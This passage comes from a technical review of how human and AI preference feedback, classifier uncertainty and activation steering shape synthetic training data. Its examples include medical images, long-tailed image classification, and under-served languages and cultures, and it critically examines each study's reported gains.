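This check repeated the judgement used for training, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that the generator learned what a pathologist accepts, but not that the images are useful. The pathologist also seems to have become stricter, accepting 38% of the original generator's images in the first round but only 21% in the later test. The improvement is much larger than that difference, but the exact percentages depend on how strict the pathologist was at the time.

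Better evidence comes from classifiers trained on the synthetic images and tested on real cells. The table gives their F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most cells of each type and raises few false alarms. The table also gives recall, which measures coverage as the share of real images that closely resemble something in the synthetic set.

| Training images | F1 score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
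| Synthetic, no feedback | 60.3 | 52.0 |
| Synthetic, automatic feedback | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Synthetic, expert feedback | 75.8 | 56.7 |
| Real | 79.0 | – |

The automatic feedback came from a classifier, which pushed the generator towards images that the classifier could easily identify as the requested cell type. This feedback raised the F1 score a little but lowered recall, probably because the easiest images to identify are typical ones. Expert feedback raised both, although none of the pathologist's criteria covered variety. Correcting a badly drawn cell type may bring the generator closer to real cells that it had missed.

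About a quarter of the improvement came from including mislabelled real images in the reward model's training, which needed no new judgements. Without those images, the F1 score was 71.8. A tenth of the pathologist's verdicts, about 390, was enough to improve the classifiers noticeably.

The pathologist could also add a category. The dataset grouped together two forms of neutrophil, another white blood cell, although a high share of the less mature "band" form can be a sign of acute infection. After the pathologist labelled examples of both forms, the retrained generator could produce either on request. Adding a category goes beyond scoring outputs against a fixed list, but both forms were already present in the real images.

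The experiment provides limited evidence about rare cases because every cell type had the same number of images. It tests what feedback does when all the data is scarce, not when some groups are much rarer than others. The classifiers also trained only on synthetic images. A laboratory with the real images would do better to train on those, and the results don't show whether adding synthetic ones would help.

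### Checklists and physicians' choices

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Approved*, combined synthetic and real images. A dermatologist designed a checklist for each of 20 skin conditions, covering the location, type, shape, colour and texture of the lesions. The generator turned a photograph of one condition into two images of a different condition on the same part of the body. GPT-4o compared both images with the checklist, and the one that met more criteria became the preferred image in a pair for DPO. GPT-4o judged 1,024 pairs this way, so the dermatologist influenced the preferences mainly through the checklist.

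The table shows how accurately two classifiers, the small ResNet18 and the stronger DINOv2, recognised the conditions in real photographs. The last column shows the share of synthetic images that medical experts judged to meet at least three of the five criteria.

| Training images | ResNet18 | DINOv2 | Met three or more criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 29.3% | 49.9% | – |
| Real + images from text prompts | 25.6% | 47.7% | 2.0% |
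| Real + altered photographs, no feedback | 31.5% | 50.7% | 18.5% |
| Real + altered photographs, reward model | 33.5% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Real + altered photographs, DPO | 38.3% | 55.0% | 55.5% |

Adding images generated from text prompts made both classifiers less accurate than using no synthetic images. Starting from a real photograph raised ResNet18's accuracy by 5.9 points, and feedback with DPO raised it by another 6.9. The checklist's detail also mattered, since ResNet18 reached only 32.8% when single-sentence descriptions replaced the detailed criteria. When only 310 real photographs were available for training, DPO images raised DINOv2's accuracy from 26.5% to 37.4%.

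But these were the 20 conditions with the most photographs in the dataset, so this again mostly tests scarcity. A second dataset, SCIN, was much less balanced, with 409 training photographs of eczema and 27 of tinea versicolor, a fungal infection. Wang and colleagues generated more images for the rarer conditions. ResNet18's accuracy rose from 23.1% to 29.4%, but its F1 score rose only from 10.9 to 12.2, which suggests the benefit was uneven. The researchers call the SCIN results suboptimal and suspect noise in the dataset.

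In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used physicians' preferences to steer the generation of synthetic images of groups that medical datasets underrepresent. In their datasets, only 10.6% of skin photographs showed dark skin, and brain scans and chest X-rays were unbalanced by age and sex. Physicians saw two synthetic images with a description such as "Age above 75, Demented" and chose the better match. For dementia, they looked for wider grooves in the brain and a shrunken cortex, and rejected images that had the right label but lacked those signs. The researchers then trained the generator on these choices with a form of DPO.

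Demographic parity, one of the fairness measures, measures how much a classifier's predictions differ across groups. For skin images, the gap was 18.2 with real photographs alone. Adding images from Stable Diffusion widened it to 25.0, while adding FairGen's images narrowed it to 4.5. For chest X-rays, the classifier's score for men rose from 0.71 to 0.74, closer to the 0.76 for women under standard training.

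The paper reports a 95.9% improvement in fairness for skin images, which matches the average of four relative changes. One measure of performance across groups tripled, a gain of 203%. The other three measures are gaps, which shrank by 42% to 75%. The improvement is large, but it doesn't mean 95.9% of the unfairness disappeared.

It is also unclear how much the physicians' preferences contributed. Besides using them, FairGen shows the generator more examples of rare combinations, adds a loss that keeps different groups distinct, and gives more weight to poorly served groups when training the classifier. The main comparison has no version that leaves out only the preferences.

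In a separate blinded review, experts compared 20 pairs of real and synthetic images of each type and chose the image in each pair that better showed the disease. They chose the synthetic image in 85% of skin pairs, 55% of X-ray pairs and 25% of brain-scan pairs. The skin result is hard to interpret because the generator may be producing textbook cases, which show the disease more clearly than photographs of patients do. The synthetic data could then lack the less typical cases that a classifier also needs to learn.

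AI models can also supply the medical judgement. *CRAFT* (Chung, El Darzi and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a generator when AI models found that its images matched a detailed description, a checklist for the disease, the correct diagnosis and a real reference image. Across four kinds of medical image, adding these images to real training data gave more accurate classifiers than adding images from a generator trained without rewards. In a blinded study, physicians also rated *CRAFT*'s chest X-rays higher.

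Chung and colleagues also tested DPO on 1,024 image pairs per dataset, with the medical model MedGemma choosing the better image in each pair. The skin images generated after DPO scored 0.331 for medical accuracy, compared with 0.376 for the generator trained without rewards and 0.417 for CRAFT. AI-judged preferences therefore don't guarantee an improvement. The accuracy score is also calculated by AI models and has the same four parts as CRAFT's reward, although Chung and colleagues used a different model to calculate it.

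### Steering by a classifier's uncertainty

The main alternative to preferences is again a measurement on the student, the model trained for the final task. *Towards Application Aligned Synthetic Surgical Image Synthesis* (2025) keeps the form of preference learning but uses the student, rather than people, to determine which synthetic images count as preferred. *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method in which the student influences each image while it is being generated, without changing the prompt or the generator's parameters.

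They first train a classifier on the real, unbalanced data. The generator then draws new pictures, and at each step it adjusts the unfinished picture $x$ in the direction

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) + \gamma\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) + \omega\,\nabla_x\, C(x, y, f).$$

The term with $p(x)$ keeps the picture realistic, and the term with $p(y \mid x)$ makes it look like the requested class $y$, such as a toucan. $C$ is a score calculated from the classifier $f$, and the numbers $\gamma$ and $\omega$ set the strength of each influence. Finally, a new classifier trains on both the real and synthetic pictures.

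The most successful choice for $C$ was entropy, which measures how unsure the classifier is:

$$C = -\sum_k f_k(x)\,\log f_k(x),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the probability it gives to class $k$. With two classes, probabilities of 99% and 1% give an entropy of 0.06, while 50% and 50% give 0.69. The rule therefore pushes the generator towards pictures that the classifier finds hard to place. In the bone-marrow experiment, the automatic feedback pushed the other way, towards cells that a classifier found easy.

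Text prompts alone caused mistakes. The generator drew the plant for "sorrel", which meant a horse in the real data, and wooden aircraft for "carpenter's plane". Askari-Hemmat and colleagues therefore also gave the generator a random real picture from the class. They randomly removed parts of the picture's numerical description so the generated images wouldn't all resemble it.

The main test used ImageNet-LT, a dataset of 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 pictures each. Synthetic pictures brought every class up to 1,300. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on a balanced validation set. "Rare" classes are those with fewer than 20 real pictures.

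| How the generator made the pictures | All classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 59.5% | 50.7% |
| Text prompt and real picture | 60.0% | 49.5% |
| Text prompt and partly removed real picture | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| The same, with entropy feedback | 65.7% | 57.7% |

Feedback raised accuracy by 2.9 points on rare classes, compared with 5.5 points across all classes. More than half of the total seven-point gain on rare classes came from the real pictures and the random removal. On the final test set, the full method reached 59.1% accuracy on rare classes, compared with 54.6% for Fill-Up, which used twice as many synthetic pictures without this feedback. The best result for the same type of classifier without synthetic pictures was 42.2%.

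On Places-LT, a similar dataset of scenes, the method beat Fill-Up by 4.9 points on rare classes but lost by 4.0 on common ones, and the overall scores were almost equal. On a third dataset, NICO++, the rare cases were combinations, such as a certain animal in water. Accuracy on the worst combination was 35.0% with real pictures, 32.7% after adding unguided synthetic ones, and 49.2% with entropy feedback. Average accuracy stayed at 85.3%.

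Unlike a preference, a classifier's uncertainty contains no judgement about whether a picture is good or correct. Uncertainty may be high because a chameleon is in an unusual pose, or because the picture no longer shows a chameleon. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues found that too much feedback moved pictures away from the requested class, so they had to tune its strength. In medicine, rewarding uncertainty could favour a cell with the wrong nucleus, which a pathologist would reject. Uncertainty is also a less direct guide to a picture's usefulness for training than data influence.

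Entropy feedback gave the highest classifier accuracy of the versions tested, even though its images scored worst on standard measures of coverage and of how well they match real images. Like selection, the method is limited to what the generator can already produce, and it uses feedback from the classifier only once.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Online Image Synthesis via Diffusion Model for Imbalanced Classification*, repeated the feedback after every pass through the training data. Their system made more images for classes with low accuracy and steered each image towards what the current classifier recognised as that class. On a set of skin images, balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 76.8% with real images alone. It rose to 80.0% with synthetic images made in advance, 80.2% with repeated feedback, and 81.5% when accuracy also determined how many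 images each class received.

Most of that gain came from having any synthetic images at all. The rule for dividing them among classes also favored low-accuracy classes only mildly. Each class received a share proportional to $e^{1-a}$, where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on that class, so a class it always got wrong received only 2.7 times as many synthetic images as one it always got right. By comparison, the largest class in the dataset had 59 times as many real images as the smallest.

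### Asking for the missing combination

Sometimes a developer already knows which combination is missing. Photographs of skis usually include a person, so a classifier may fail to recognise skis on their own. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, address this without preferences or feedback from the student. Their method, DecoupleGen, works as follows:

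1. It fine-tunes a generator on one real photograph, so that the generator learns a new "word" for the background.
2. It prompts the generator for the object with that background, but without its usual companion, or with a different one.
3. An existing model labels the objects in the new picture, and the method discards the picture if the companion is still there or the main object is missing.

Editing the person out of the photograph can leave the skis floating in the air. DecoupleGen redraws the whole scene, so it can put the skis on the ground.

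On the NICO dataset used in the earlier feedback experiment, DecoupleGen matched entropy feedback's 49.2% accuracy on the worst combination and had a slightly higher average accuracy of 85.8%. DecoupleGen doesn't use the classifier's uncertainty, so that signal isn't essential when the developer can list the missing combinations.

A harder test used COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects in each. The table shows average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. The first two columns cover 20 objects that each often appear with a particular other object.

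| Method | Without companion | With companion | All 171 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pictures only | 24.1 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
| Real pictures, with more weight on rare cases | 28.2 | 59.9 | 55.4 |
| Classifier feedback, 18,000 synthetic pictures | 25.6 | 65.0 | 56.1 |
| DecoupleGen, 18,000 synthetic pictures | 27.2 | 65.6 | 56.4 |
| DecoupleGen, 96,000 synthetic pictures | 29.5 | 66.4 | 57.0 |

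Giving rare cases more weight raised the score on them but lowered it on common ones by 4.9 points. With 96,000 images, DecoupleGen raised the score on both, by 5.4 points for rare cases (objects without their usual companion) and by 1.6 points for common ones (objects with it).

The comparison with classifier feedback is less even than it appears in the table, because DecoupleGen's prompts specified which companion to remove or replace, while the prompts for classifier feedback named only the object. With the object-only prompts and no feedback, the score for objects without their companion was 23.9, so classifier feedback added 1.7 points. The final check, which kept only successful pictures, also mattered. When Liang and colleagues chose DecoupleGen pictures at random instead, its score fell from 27.2 to 25.7, about the same as classifier feedback with the check.

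For a very rare disease, there may be only one photograph to start from, and fine-tuning a generator on each photograph is slow. *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) describes a method that works from one photograph without retraining the generator. The synthetic images improved classifiers' performance at low false-alarm rates. Experts assessed the images, but the method didn't use their preferences to train the generator.

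DecoupleGen also left much of the original problem unsolved. Even with 96,000 extra pictures, classifiers scored 29.5 for objects without their usual companion and 66.4 for objects with it. The generator introduced new associations. Handbags appeared with people less often than in the real data, but wine glasses appeared with dining tables more often.

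## Does preference feedback help under-served languages and cultures?

For most of the world's languages, developers have less text to train a generator on, fewer people to compare outputs, and weaker AI judges. Preference feedback might still help. A judge can pick the best answer to each prompt if several generators can write the language, and people who know the local customs can reject outputs that get them wrong. Researchers have tried both approaches, but rarely in the languages with the least data.

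### Letting several generators compete

A model that writes good English may write poor Turkish. In 2024, Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Arbitrage*, therefore used several generators instead of one:

1. They took 10,000 English prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used a translation model to produce versions in Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Turkish and Ukrainian.
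2. Between three and five generators were available for each language. Three general models covered all seven languages, and specialists in one language or a group of languages covered some of them.
3. A reward model scored the answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the best one.
4. A student with 8 billion parameters trained on the 70,000 winning answers.

This is best-of-$k$ selection with candidates from different models. GPT-4 then compared the student's answers with those of students trained on a single generator's data. The average gain was 56.5%, and the gain over the best single generator was 28.1%. These percentages seem to compare wins with losses, so a gain of 50% would mean three wins for every two losses.

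Odumakinde and colleagues report a gain of 56.1% for the two medium-resource languages, Turkish and Ukrainian, and 35.7% for the five high-resource ones. But their figures for individual languages don't clearly support this contrast. Among the high-resource languages, Chinese gained 114.5%, Arabic 75.7%, English 55.2%, German 31.7% and French 22.5%, a simple average of 59.9%. Turkish and Ukrainian did gain the most when the comparison was with a student model trained on answers from randomly chosen generators. None of the seven languages was low-resource, so the experiment didn't test the languages with the least data.

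Even without a reward model to score individual answers, assigning each language to a specialist generator gave a gain of 34.7%. On three multilingual tests with fixed answers, the student scored 59.9% with this rule and 59.5% with the reward model's choices, up from 58.4% before training.

The reward model chose the Turkish specialist for only 0.6% of Turkish prompts, although the specialist led a public ranking for Turkish. The specialist may have written worse answers, or the reward model may have misjudged them. The researchers chose this reward model partly for its strong results on RewardBench, an English test, and they do not report having Turkish speakers check its choices.

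Generating answers directly in each language worked much better than translating English ones. When both sets of answers came from Llama 3, the student model trained on answers written in the target language had a 48.9% gain over the one trained on translations.

### Which generators write good data?

A developer who can't generate several answers to every prompt needs to know which generator to use. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) compared ten generators in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese. Its measure included an AI judge's opinion, but the study didn't use preferences to steer the generators.

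Each generator wrote about 10,500 examples per language. Half of the score described the data itself: how varied the prompts and answers were, how predictable the answers were to the untrained student, and how an AI judge rated them from 1 to 5. The other half came from testing a trained student on cultural knowledge, chat and mathematics. For each test, the researchers calculated

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{base}}},$$

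where $s_{\text{base}}$ is the score before training and $s_{\text{reference}}$ is the score of an existing instruction-trained version of the same model. If these are 40 and 60, a student that scores 50 has recovered half the gap. The researchers put both halves on a common scale on which zero is average.

Gemma 3 27B scored highest, at 0.73, just ahead of Aya Expanse 32B at 0.71. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.14, below the much smaller Gemma 3 4B at 0.47. Neither a generator's size nor its benchmark results reliably predicted its score, but traits of the data were more useful. Longer, more varied prompts and fluent, varied answers accounted for most of the differences in data quality. A simple model using the quality measures explained about two-thirds of the variation in student performance ($R^2$ of 0.66), but it pooled all six languages, so some of this fit may reflect differences between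 languages rather than between generators.

Miranda and colleagues trained student models on between 1,000 and 50,000 examples from the best generator in Arabic, German and Indonesian, and found that the gains diminished beyond 10,000. They then applied their advice to Tagalog, which they had not used in the scoring. A student trained on 10,000 public examples scored 47.2 on a Filipino benchmark. With 10,000 examples from GPT-4o mini the score was 47.7, and with 10,000 from the recommended generator it was 49.5. Increasing the recommended generator's set to 25,000 examples added only 0.2 points.

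Languages that make up a larger share of web text tended to get higher scores. The AI judge's ratings may also be less useful for languages with a smaller share. The table compares two rankings of the ten generators, one by the judge's average rating of their data and one by the average gap their students recovered. The correlations, calculated from the published averages, are 1 when the rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Czech is left out because its students' results were almost identical.

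| Language | Share of web text | Correlation between judge's ratings and student results |
|---|---|---|
| German | 6.0% | 0.53 |
| Japanese | 5.2% | 0.54 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 0.84 |
| Indonesian | 1.0% | 0.04 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | −0.22 |

In Arabic, the generator with the highest rating from the judge, Command A, produced the students with the worst results, and the generator with the second-lowest rating produced the best. This doesn't prove that the judge fails in Arabic, because ten generators per language is a small sample and the gap measure becomes erratic when the reference model is hardly better than the untrained one. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't assume a judge that works in Spanish will work equally well in other languages.

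### When human examples pull ahead

Synthetic examples can be nearly as good as human ones when a developer needs only a few. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 11 languages, including Welsh, Telugu, Azerbaijani and Swahili. After seeing ten human examples, Llama 3 70B wrote texts for tasks such as identifying a topic or a user's intent. It then rejected unsuitable texts, such as those that had switched to English.

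With up to about 100 examples, a small classifier learned about as much from synthetic texts as from human ones. Beyond that, human examples kept improving it, while the benefit of synthetic ones levelled off. At 400 examples, training on human data gave results up to 10 percentage points better in low- and medium-resource languages and up to 5 points better in English and German.

Pecher and colleagues attribute the difference to the synthetic texts being less varied. They filtered the texts only for acceptability, so a method that also rewards variety might reduce the difference.

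Synthetic data was still valuable where human examples were unavailable. In the low-resource languages, small classifiers trained on it were on average 13 points more accurate than the large model that generated it. In English and German, the advantage was 5 to 6 points.

### Asking people who know the place

A model can write flawless Arabic and still give a visitor to Egypt advice about holding hands in public that suits Lebanon, where it is more acceptable. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel et al., 2026) introduces ArabPref, a dataset built to address such differences across the 22 countries of the Arab League.

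Descriptions of customs came from travel blogs, embassy advice and an existing cultural database. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned these into preference pairs, each with one behaviour that people in a country prefer and one that they discourage. Forty specialists, two or three per country and nearly all living in their native country, then reviewed the 3,894 English pairs intended for testing. The specialists rejected 15.25% of the pairs, which left 3,300.

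Rejection rates varied widely between countries. The specialists rejected none of the 329 pairs for Egypt, but 112 of 144 for Somalia and 86 of 137 for Djibouti. Somalia and Djibouti accounted for 7% of the candidates and a third of the rejections. The list of web sources for individual countries omits both, but it also omits Oman and Bahrain, which each had only one pair rejected.

Judging by the counts, the 15,530 English training pairs had no similar cut, so specialists decided what entered the test set, while the training set relied on Gemini's interpretation of the written sources. If the Somali training pairs contain errors at the same rate as those the specialists reviewed, about 380 of the 488 would misrepresent local customs.

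Liang and colleagues trained several models on the pairs. The table gives the Arabic results after DPO for Qwen 2.5 and for Jais, which specialises in Arabic. GPT-4o rated the cultural appropriateness of their answers from 1 to 5. The models also answered 992 multiple-choice questions that native speakers had checked. CARE is an earlier preference dataset with human judgements.

| Training pairs | Jais: rating | Jais: questions | Qwen: rating | Qwen: questions |
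|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.40 | 39.4% | 3.89 | 57.6% |
| ArabPref | 4.24 | 40.2% | 4.01 | 58.0% |
| CARE | 3.36 | 45.6% | 4.21 | 57.6% |
| Both | 4.28 | 43.1% | 4.27 | 58.7% |

ArabPref raised Jais's rating substantially but its multiple-choice accuracy by only 0.8 points, less than the standard error of about 1.6. CARE did the reverse. The multiple-choice questions were designed to be hard, and two of the wrong answers usually described customs from other countries. Training on ArabPref may have taught Jais to write answers that sound culturally aware without teaching it which custom belongs to which country. GPT-4o, which can make cultural mistakes itself, may also have given high ratings for the wrong things. Its ratings agreed moderately well with people's (correlation above 0.60).

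The results were better in English, where ArabPref raised Jais's accuracy by 3.0 points and Qwen's by 3.7. Using a more capable model raised accuracy far more than training on either dataset. Qwen3.6-Plus answered 76.5% of the Arabic questions correctly without any of this training.

All the Arabic text is in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, so the experiment doesn't test the dialects people speak at home. Treating each country as a unit also hides differences within it. Liang and colleagues list both dialects and regional variation as future work.

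### Where cultural content disappears

Selection can't add cultural knowledge if no prompt requires it. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label whether each of 5.6 million examples from public datasets contained cultural content, such as customs, food, holidays or social values. The table shows the share that did.

| Dataset | Purpose | Cultural content |
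|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining on web text | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Teaching a model to follow instructions | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Alignment with preferences | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Teaching a model to reason | 0.8% |
| PRISM | Alignment, with prompts from people in many countries | 50.3% |
| Aya Dataset | Instructions written by a multilingual community | 68.0% |

The share of cultural content drops sharply between the pretraining and instruction data, is somewhat higher in the alignment data than in the instruction data, and is almost zero in the reasoning data. Sahu and colleagues nevertheless describe a steady decline through the stages of training.

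One cause of the drop is that about 42% of the labelled instruction examples are mathematics, which seldom mentions culture. But this explains only part of it. If each subject had as much cultural content in the instruction data as in the web text, the overall share with cultural content would be about 35% instead of 12%. In the humanities and arts, for example, the share falls from 88% in the web text to 49% in the instruction data.

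Some of the drop may also come from how the researchers measured it. They labelled whole web documents but only the prompts in the later datasets, and a short prompt has less room for a cultural reference. They also took the same number of documents from almost every language in CulturaX, so small languages have much more weight in the 65% figure than in the full collection. Human reviewers often disagreed with each other, and with the model, about what counts as cultural. The difference between the stages is large enough to remain despite considerable measurement error, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

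UltraFeedback also supplied the prompts for *Multilingual Arbitrage*. All of them were originally in English and, if that sample was typical, fewer than a fifth had any cultural content. Translation alone did not add cultural variety, so although the reward model could choose the best Turkish answer to a prompt, few of the prompts were questions that someone in Turkey would ask. More generally, Sahu and colleagues found that adding languages to a dataset widened the range of places it covered but did not keep raising its share of cultural content.

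They also tested two remedies on a model with 3.35 billion parameters. First, they trained it further on only the cultural examples from a translated instruction dataset. This raised its score on a test of social norms by only 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 5.0. Second, they kept all the data and added labels for features such as culture, subject and place. Compared with training on the same data without labels, this raised the norms score by 8.0 points and left the mathematics score unchanged, but lowered the score on a test of everyday cultural knowledge by 1.0. Labels can help a model use the cultural content it has, but they can't supply customs that are missing from the data.

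### Steering a generator from the inside

Developers can also steer a generator in a low-resource language without asking anyone to judge its outputs. One method, activation steering, changes the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it generates text. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried this in 11 languages, including Amharic, Javanese, Maltese and Sundanese.

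One of their two versions tries to make the text more natural. The researchers took sentences written by people and used a translation model to translate them into another language and back, which tends to make them less natural. They ran both versions through the generator and averaged its activations for each. The difference gives a direction:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{human}} - \bar{h}_{\text{back-translated}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v,$$

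where $h$ is the generator's activation at a chosen layer, $h'$ is the activation after steering, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The contrast resembles a preference pair labelled by origin instead of by a judge. The other version uses the difference between one language's average activations and those of the other languages, which pushes the generator towards that language.

Four generators then produced small datasets for classifying topics and sentiment, and a classifier was trained on each. The table shows the gain in F1 score, in points, from steering the generators towards natural text at an early layer, averaged over all four.

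| Language | Prompt without examples | Prompt with human examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | +5.5 | +1.1 |
| Javanese | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Maltese | +2.8 | +3.4 |
| Sundanese | +3.6 | +1.6 |
| All 11 languages | +3.3 | +2.4 |

The gains are modest but fairly consistent. The Amharic average depends heavily on one generator, Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 13.1 points without examples. Steering at early layers also made the generated texts more varied, and low variety was probably why synthetic data fell behind in the experiment by Pecher and colleagues.

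The method needs access to the generator's internals and some human-written text in the language. Applying it too strongly made the Llama models repeat themselves or produce no text. For the results in the table, Cegin and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose the strength separately for each combination of language, task, generator and layer. A developer working in a very low-resource language may not have such data.

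We can't tell whether steering works better than choosing answers with a reward model, because the gains in *Multilingual Arbitrage* are based on which chat answers GPT-4 preferred, while the steering results are classification scores. The two experiments also share only German as a test language. The closest comparison is with human data, since Pecher and colleagues used similar tasks. Steering's gain of two or three points is well short of the 10-point lead that human examples reached in their study, but the steered datasets contained only 100 to 140 texts, and human data was barely ahead at that size.

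### When the judge barely knows the language

Selecting answers depends on how well the judge's scores track real quality. Suppose both the scores and the true quality of the answers follow bell curves, with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. Keeping the top-scoring answer out of $k$ then improves the average true quality by

$$\rho\, m_k$$

standard deviations, where $m_k$ is the expected value of the highest of $k$ random draws from a standard bell curve. For five candidates, $m_5$ is about 1.16. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 improves quality by 0.70 standard deviations, and one with a correlation of 0.1 by only 0.12, at the same cost. If the correlation is −0.2, perhaps because the judge prefers answers that read like translated English or marks down a dialect, selection makes the data worse by 0.23.

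None of these experiments measured that correlation in a language that reward models handle poorly. *Multilingual Arbitrage* used its reward model in languages with at least a moderate amount of data. Cegin and colleagues included languages with very little data but didn't use a reward model. A direct test would have a reward model choose among candidates in a language such as Amharic or Javanese, ask speakers whether they agree with its choices, and compare a student trained on those choices with one trained on random candidates. Training a third student on a steered generator's output would show how the two methods compare.

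A developer could run the first part of this test before paying for extra candidates. If speakers judge 200 pairs of answers, the standard error of their agreement with the reward model is about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a model that agrees with them 60% of the time from one that agrees only at chance. The judgments would cost at least $200 at Lambert's estimate of the price of human preferences, and probably more where few speakers are available.

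## Should the judgements come from people or from AI models?

Because AI judgements cost much less than human ones, a useful comparison fixes the budget instead of the number of examples. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human or Synthetic?* for two tasks, replying helpfully and summarizing Reddit posts. They estimated that a human-labelled preference pair cost about $1.30, based on crowdworker costs for a 2022 dataset. A synthetic pair cost 1.0 cents for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarization.

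Judging accounted for almost all of the cost of the synthetic data. A generator with 8 billion parameters wrote the helpfulness conversations for $16. A larger AI judge then compared the two answers in each pair 32 times, in random order, and the majority vote became the label. This judging cost $1,053. Human labels were still 67 to 127 times as expensive.

### What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5), first on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the pairs. An AI judge compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers.

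For helpfulness, $100 bought 76 human-labelled pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones. Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every shared budget, from $100 to $1,000. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, then results levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

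Models trained on human data improved more slowly but kept improving for longer. The best human source for helpfulness barely changed the models at the shared budgets. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 pairs, it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

On summarization, human data never caught up. Qwen could already summarize fairly well, and training it on 230 human-labelled pairs lowered its win rate from 41% to 20%. It took about 6,000 pairs to get back to 41%, and 12,000 pairs, which cost $15,600, raised it only to 53%.

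Splitting the budget between human and synthetic data didn't help. When the researchers spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data, the average result was almost always worse than with the better source alone. For Llama on summarization, the mixtures scored 52% to 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

The type of human data also mattered. Training on one dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit scores made all three models worse. Reddit users also vote for jokes and for comments they happen to see first, so a high score is weak evidence that a comment is helpful.

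These results strongly support starting with synthetic data on ordinary English tasks. They are weaker evidence on who should do the judging, because the prompts, answers and labels all differed between the datasets. The human-labelled summaries come from a dataset published in 2020, so some of the gap may reflect weaker summaries rather than worse judgements. The AI judge that scored the summaries was also told to put conciseness ahead of coverage. That may have favoured the models trained on synthetic data, whose summaries averaged 92 tokens, against 213 for those trained on human data.

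Two of the researchers checked the AI judge on 50 comparisons per task and agreed with it between 66% and 78% of the time. They agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summarization, so the judge agreed with them about as often as a third person would have. But the experiment didn't cover underrepresented groups, which an AI judge is more likely to get wrong.

### Whose preferences does an AI judge reproduce?

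*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) compared four AI judges with 60 people, five from each of 12 countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan, Germany and the United States. The participants read short invented exchanges and said whether the AI system in them had behaved badly, for example by stereotyping someone or encouraging a delusion. In one exchange, the system rejected a folk explanation for an illness but agreed to record the supposed cause alongside the symptoms for a doctor to read. Participants had to decide whether that endorsed the belief.

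The exchanges tested 11 underlying questions. The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries for only one of them, and for four questions the majority answered "yes" in some countries and "no" in others. The best AI judges agreed fairly well with the human majorities, at about 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their answers varied less between countries than people's did.

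The evidence for cultural differences is weaker than it looks. Ayad and colleagues adapted the exchanges to each country, so people in Germany and Pakistan never judged the same text. People from the same country also disagreed a lot, with agreement on the same scale averaging 0.28 and ranging from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. With that much noise, the 12 countries would rarely all agree even if culture made no difference. If each country independently reached the most common answer 80% of the time, all 12 would match on only 7% of questions. Some of the variation that the AI judges missed may therefore have been noise.

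*Jury Duty* (2026) provides a cleaner test, because American and Chinese annotators judged the same culturally ambiguous items. People agreed within each group, but agreement between the groups was below chance. The best AI judge matched the Chinese annotators better, with an agreement of 0.27. Averaging its agreement across all annotators would have hidden which group it matched better.

The errors can be large for smaller communities. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of five African communities rated how well AI-generated stories fitted their culture. Xichangana representatives gave the stories 24.5 points on average, while AI judges gave them between 60 and 69. The judges did best on Hausa stories. Hausa representatives also agreed with one another most, and Xichangana representatives least, so the judges may have done worse on Xichangana stories partly because those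 stories were harder to rate. But random disagreement among people wouldn't explain why all the AI judges scored the Xichangana stories so much higher than the representatives did.

### Tuning may remove what a judge needs

Language models used as judges have usually been tuned on preferences first. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) examined how this tuning changes a model's internal activations. The average activations for preferred and rejected answers already differed in models without the tuning. Tuning widened this gap by up to 40% on standard preference datasets, but shrank or removed it on the multinational PRISM dataset.

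Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that tuned models make poor judges for people whose preferences differ from those in the tuning data. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The models were small (the clearest example has 1 billion parameters), and a gap in average activations doesn't show whether a model would choose correctly between two answers.

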